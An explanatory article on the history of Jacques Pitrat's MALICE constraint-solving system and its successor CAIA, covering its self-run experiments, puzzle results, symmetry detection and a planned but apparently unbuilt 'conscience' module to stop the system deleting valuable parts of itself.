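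According to Quinqueton, the user of the 2009 version could ask for rules alone, a search program alone, or rules followed by a search program. By then a different CAIA agent, MANAGER, wrote the search programs, according to the abstract of Pitrat's 2008 report.

### How good was it?

Pitrat's showpiece was a classic puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
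  ROBERT
```

In the second column from the left, O plus E, plus anything carried, gives O. So E must be 0 with nothing carried in, or 9 with 1 carried in. According to the slides, this was the only choice MALICE had to make. E = 9 leads to 526485 + 197485 = 723970, and E = 0 leads to a contradiction, so the solution is unique.

The 2001 paper gives two binary choices for the same result, and Pitrat said he did not know many people who could do as well. The slides probably describe a different version of MALICE or different settings. Two binary choices produce a search tree with three end points. Pitrat had reported three to five end points for ALICE, so the 2001 figure matched ALICE's best, and the figure in the slides was slightly better.

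SIREN's search program needed more than 20 million attempts on this puzzle. Pitrat blamed the fixed order in which it considered the letters, whereas MALICE and ALICE could choose the next letter based on what they had just deduced. But the number of attempts isn't comparable to the size of MALICE's tree, which leaves out all the rules that MALICE tried without success. Pitrat called this search among methods "metacombinatorics" and readily accepted that it could be large, since a computer can try far more methods than a person. A well-written compiled program could probably check all 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters within a few seconds on a 2001 PC. Pitrat did not give times for the puzzle, so the result shows that MALICE could find a short proof, but not that it found the answer faster.

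There is little evidence for a broader comparison with ALICE. Pitrat remarked in 1996 that the results were comparable, but he meant those of the solver in his 1993 book, not the MALICE of 2001. He considered this notable because few AI systems had been rebuilt with their original performance, though he gave no figures. Nobody else seems to have published a comparison of MALICE with ALICE or with the commercial constraint solvers of the time.

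Some outside evidence supports the idea that declarative descriptions can compete with specially written code. In *De l'influence de Jacques Pitrat sur mes recherches en programmation par contraintes*, Beldiceanu (2022) recalls a special algorithm, presented in 2002, for the constraint that one list of numbers must not come after another in dictionary order. Beldiceanu and Mats Carlsson described the same constraint as an automaton, a small diagram of states and the steps between them. A solver using this description ruled out the same values as the special algorithm, with equivalent performance. However, this was only one constraint, in a solver other than MALICE, and people had to design the automaton.

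People had done most of the design of MALICE too. Pitrat wrote its 70 rules, which he thought were too few, since a human expert has a much wider range of methods. He hoped that MALICE would create rules itself in the very long term. He also wrote the action sequences, one set for each kind of problem, and the knowledge for choosing where to branch. MALICE could use all this to write a search program for a new problem without his help. But the knowledge for writing search programs was still in MACISTE's rule language, which Pitrat did not consider declarative enough for MALICE to modify. If a search program was slow, MALICE could not yet correct the knowledge that had produced it.

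## How far could MALICE study itself, and what passed into CAIA?

Pitrat thought a program could take over much of an AI researcher's work. His main evidence was the development of Rolling Stone, a Sokoban program. Its designers had raised its score from 0 to 57 of 90 problems, and Pitrat could restate each of their steps as a general principle. The last three steps, which raised the score from 48 to 57, are the closest to what MALICE could do by 2001.

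| Change to Rolling Stone | Problems solved | Pitrat's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer moves that the previous moves strongly influence | 50 | Favour actions that depend on earlier ones |
| Nearly double the penalty for positions with a known difficulty | 54 | Treat a sign of difficulty as worse than the calculation suggests |
| After a while, start again with a different way of breaking ties | 57 | Change the settings instead of using up the time |

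Pitrat called the second principle doubtful and added another, that one should check carefully whether a doubtful principle really helps. Checking takes no new idea, only the patience to change a number, run the problems again and compare the results. Pitrat noted that researchers also had no room in their papers for all their results, so others found it hard to reproduce a system's performance. He began by giving MALICE the job of running these tests. MALICE could not invent new methods, such as learning patterns from failures, which had brought Rolling Stone's largest gains.

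### MALICE's experiments

MALICE could change four kinds of setting. It could skip all trials below a chosen priority, switch off a rule, alter a priority in an action sequence, or change how much a guide counted when choosing where to branch. After each attempt it recorded the computing time, the size of the search tree and the number of constraints it had created. If time ran out, it estimated how much of the whole tree it had covered, though Pitrat admitted this estimate was imprecise.

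His 2001 paper, in the volume by Pitrat and colleagues, lists the experiments that MALICE was already running:

- After solving a problem by branching, solve it again with a search program, and report an anomaly if the program is slower.
- Solve the same problem with higher and higher priority thresholds.
- If a solution used nothing below a certain priority, forbid everything below it and try again.
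- Switch off a rule that has rarely or never helped.
- Switch off a rule for no particular reason, out of curiosity.
- Change a rule's priorities so that it runs more or less often.

MALICE had to work unattended. When an error interrupted it, MALICE recorded the problem and carried on, and when memory ran out, it cleared some. It also kept a journal of its experiments to avoid repeating them.

Several of the experiments depend on knowing which trials a solution needed. MALICE found these by working backwards through its trace, the record of everything it had done. For example, if trial 90 gave X the value 4 using a constraint from trial 31, which trial 12 had made possible, MALICE kept all three trials. It also kept trials that removed a possible value, because a removal can tighten a bound elsewhere without leaving an obvious link. The resulting set, which Pitrat called an explanation of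 the solution, may therefore include some unnecessary trials, but he reported that it was still a small fraction of the total.

The explanation could show that a rule ran constantly but hardly ever contributed, or that a rule with a very low priority had been essential. The search tree gave other clues. If Y was 8 for all five values of X, there might have been a way to prove Y = 8 before branching on X. If X = 2 led straight to a contradiction, a rule might have removed that value beforehand. In either case, the obvious experiment was to rerun the problem and allow many more rules just before the choice.

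### Predictions that failed

If no trial at the lowest priority had helped, MALICE would forbid such trials and predict a tree of the same size, with fewer trials and in less time. It would report an anomaly if the result clearly differed from the prediction.

Pitrat explained why a sensible prediction might fail. A useless trial can create a useless constraint, and MALICE counts constraints to help choose which unknown to branch on. If the trial is removed, the constraint disappears too, and MALICE may branch on a different unknown. The new run will then be worse if the original choice happened to be a good one. The trace analysis cannot detect this because it follows the deductions, and the useless constraint played no part in them. A prediction might also fail because of a bug in MALICE, and Pitrat wanted the system to report such failures to him.

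To make good predictions, MALICE needed laws about what each setting does. It had found some for single problems. On problem P14, for instance, raising the priority threshold led to many more failed branches but a shorter running time. It had not yet found general laws, and Pitrat himself had no settled one for running time. In one part of the paper he wrote that accepting lower priorities often makes a solution take longer to find, and in another that it generally reduces computing time.

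### Problem P34

Pitrat's best example of a surprise was a problem he called P34, though he didn't say what it was about. MALICE spent ten minutes on it at each priority threshold.

| Lowest priority allowed | Share of the search completed |
|---|---|
| very low | 1% |
| low, fairly low or medium | about 1–2% |
| fairly high | 31% |
| high or very high | about 1–2% |

The single peak near the middle was harder to understand than a gradual rise or fall would have been. At a steady pace, a search that was 31% complete after ten minutes would take about 32 minutes in total, compared with 8 to 17 hours at the other thresholds. MALICE restarted with the threshold at "fairly high" and a time limit four times as long, and solved the problem.

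Pitrat attributed the peak to luck. MALICE had probably branched on the unknowns in a much better order at that threshold. He saw two ways to use this. One was to keep that order and lower the threshold again, since more rules usually mean a smaller tree. The other was to improve the knowledge for choosing where to branch, which had presumably led to poor choices at the other six thresholds.

Pitrat described both as opportunities but did not report that MALICE had taken either. He wrote that MALICE could run experiments, find laws and detect anomalies, but could not yet take full advantage of the anomalies. So it had solved P34 without getting better at choosing where to branch on the next problem. Pitrat also seems to have supplied the explanation in terms of luck, which was the part of the work that required a researcher.

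This gap remained eight years later. In the *Note on the Terminology* and first chapter of his 2009 book on CAIA, Pitrat wrote that CAIA analysed its experiments but that he still had to interpret the analyses. CAIA could also find which instructions had caused a bug, but he had to correct them.

### The "moral conscience"

Pitrat intended to intervene less and less as MALICE developed. To keep it from going astray, he proposed a robust module, which he compared to a "moral conscience", that would watch over everything. Its general principles would delay or forbid operations that were too dangerous. He was worried about damage to the system rather than harm to people, and his example was the permanent deletion of parts that had taken a lot of work to create and had long performed very well.

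The experiments show how such damage might happen. Pitrat knew that a rule could be useless for some problems and very useful for others, so a system that deleted a rule because it had not helped with the last fifty problems might lose one it needed for the next.

In 2001 this module was only a plan. The 2009 book, *Artificial Beings*, has a chapter called "Implementing a Conscience", which includes a section on CAIA's. By then Pitrat was using "conscience" more broadly, to mean a system's ability to judge what it is doing. The book's opening gives examples from CAIA, which could tell good results from poor ones, decide whether a problem it had created was interesting enough to keep, and order waiting tasks by importance and ease. An autonomous researcher needs all three abilities, but none of them prevents it from deleting something valuable.

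Pitrat probably never built the guardian. Sabah (2022), in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*, still described it as something that "should" exist and gave the same example of deletion. In slides with the same title, Sabah (2020) credited CAIA with only "certain aspects" of an artificial conscience. CAIA did have a watchdog called ZEUS, which checked the rest of the system and could restart part of it. That would help if CAIA got stuck, but there is no sign that ZEUS could veto a deletion.

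Sabah also thought it highly desirable that autonomous systems have no access to their own values. This would have been an awkward exception in CAIA, because Pitrat wanted its knowledge to be as declarative as possible so that the system could examine and change it.

### What CAIA inherited

Pitrat treated CAIA as a continuation of his earlier work. In 2009 he said there had been around 1,500 successive versions since an initial state in 1985, when he was working on MACISTE. The generated C grew from about 139,000 lines in MACISTE in 2001 to about 506,000 in the copy of CAIA that Starynkevitch measured.

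Jean-Yves Lucas, who had built SIREN, briefly describes CAIA as a hierarchy of five agents in *La prise en compte des symétries dans CAIA* (Lucas, 2022). In the table below, "documented" means that accounts of both systems include the same component or working task. "Resemblance" means that the agent does something like what Pitrat was planning in 2001, but there is no record of how one led to the other.

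| Agent | Job in CAIA | Counterpart in 2001 | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALICE | Solves the problem it receives from MONITOR | MALICE | Documented |
| MONITOR | Checks whether MALICE is advancing or going in circles, and which unknown to try next | MALICE's own choice of where to branch | Documented |
| | | The planned extra monitoring | Resemblance |
| MANAGER | Chooses tasks, runs experiments and writes search programs | MALICE's experiments and search programs | Documented |
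| | Creates new problems and finds symmetries | A proposed search for symmetries | Resemblance |
| ADVISOR | Checks whether MANAGER's tasks are worthwhile | Planned metamonitoring | Resemblance |
| ZEUS | Checks the other four agents and restarts MANAGER if necessary | Recovery from errors, and the planned "conscience" | Resemblance |

MALICE therefore had a narrower job in CAIA than in 2001, when the name covered both the experiments and the solving. MANAGER took over most of a researcher's work.

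The 2009 MALICE had three solving modes, which Quinqueton calls "intelligent" (rules alone), "combinatorial" (a search program alone) and "improved combinatorial" (rules, then a search program). Only the plain combinatorial mode was new, since in 2001 MALICE always applied its rules first. It was useful for experiments because comparing it with the improved mode shows how much time the rules save.

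CAIA also kept the idea of extracting an explanation from the trace. Quinqueton retells an example from Pitrat's blog, a puzzle attributed to the writer Antoine de Saint-Exupéry. The task is to find positive whole numbers A, B and C and a prime number P such that

A × B = 311,850 × P

A² + B² = C²

CAIA first found that A and B are interchangeable and added B ≤ A. It then proved that P is 2, using an argument about odd and even numbers. If A, B and C are all even, for instance, A × B is a multiple of 4. Since 311,850 is not, P must be even, and the only even prime is 2. A × B is therefore 2 × 311,850, or 623,700. CAIA tried the 90 remaining pairs and found two solutions. In one, A is 825, B is 756 and C is 1,119. In the other, A is 1,155, B is 540 and C is 1,275.

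CAIA numbered its constraints as it created them. The first added constraint that the proof needed was number 22, so the explanation leaves out the 18 that CAIA had added before it. Pitrat thought the resulting short proof was clearer than the mathematicians' proof, which is even shorter and involves no backtracking but introduces three extra unknowns.

### The magic cube

Symmetry handling is the best example of CAIA using its own solver to prepare a problem. In the magic cube problem that Lucas describes, the task is to place the numbers from 1 to 27 in the cells of a 3 × 3 × 3 cube so that the nine cells in each of fifteen planes add up to the same total. Rotating or reflecting any solution gives another, so a solver that ignores symmetry repeats the same work many times.

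Before the solving began, MANAGER looked for such symmetries by giving MALICE another problem, that of finding a way to rearrange the 27 unknowns that left the set of constraints unchanged. MALICE solved this with the same knowledge it used for any other problem, instead of trying every arrangement.

The search is harder than it sounds because a rearrangement may turn one constraint into another. Take these two constraints:

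V1 + V2 = V3

V4 + V5 = V6

Swapping V1 with V4, V2 with V5 and V3 with V6 turns each constraint into the other, which leaves the problem as a whole unchanged. A solver that required each constraint to stay the same would miss this symmetry, so MALICE has to match up the constraints as well as the unknowns.

MALICE found 47 symmetries for the cube, which is correct because a cube has 48 rotations and reflections, including the one that leaves it unchanged. MANAGER then added constraints so that the solver would not have to find all 48 versions of each solution. Six of the 47 symmetries move cell 1 to cell 9, both of them corners, and the constraint V1 < V9 breaks all six. MANAGER needed only 14 constraints in total.

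It did miss the symmetry that replaces every number V by 28 − V. This turns one solution into another because each plane must add up to 126, and 9 × 28 − 126 is also 126. MANAGER tried rearranging the cells but not changing the numbers in them, and it would also have needed the sum of 126 to find this symmetry. Pitrat acknowledged that finding all the symmetries of a problem was very difficult.

Accounts differ on when Pitrat introduced the method for handling symmetries. Lucas remembers reading a draft by Pitrat in about 2000 that described it, and finding it strikingly new and elegant. Yet in September 2001 Pitrat listed a search for symmetries as future work. He suggested starting with the simple case of two unknowns, A and B, that appear only in the same sum, where adding the constraint A ≤ B avoids duplicate solutions. The 2001 paper is better evidence of what MALICE could do at the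 time, since Lucas was writing about twenty years later. The draft may have described a plan or an early trial. The method was certainly working by 2008, when Pitrat included finding symmetries among MANAGER's tasks.

### After MALICE

By 2009, CAIA had run on its own several times for more than a month, and Pitrat usually stopped it because he had already seen more than enough to improve. According to Baron and Grandbastien's *Introduction*, he reported on its experiments in his blog from 2013 to 2019, the year he died. Starynkevitch then presented RefPerSys as a future successor, in which each new feature would help to generate the next version. Unlike Pitrat, he wanted the system to make full use of existing software and to have declarative knowledge about how to do so. The automation of AI research has since advanced by a different route. In *Nature*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described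 The AI Scientist, which uses language models to carry out research and write papers, one of which scored well enough for acceptance at a peer-reviewed workshop. Language models learn from large amounts of text and do not depend on hand-written declarative rules. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that the system produced much better papers with newer models, and better ones with more computing power. MALICE, by contrast, depended on Pitrat to work out what its anomalies meant.
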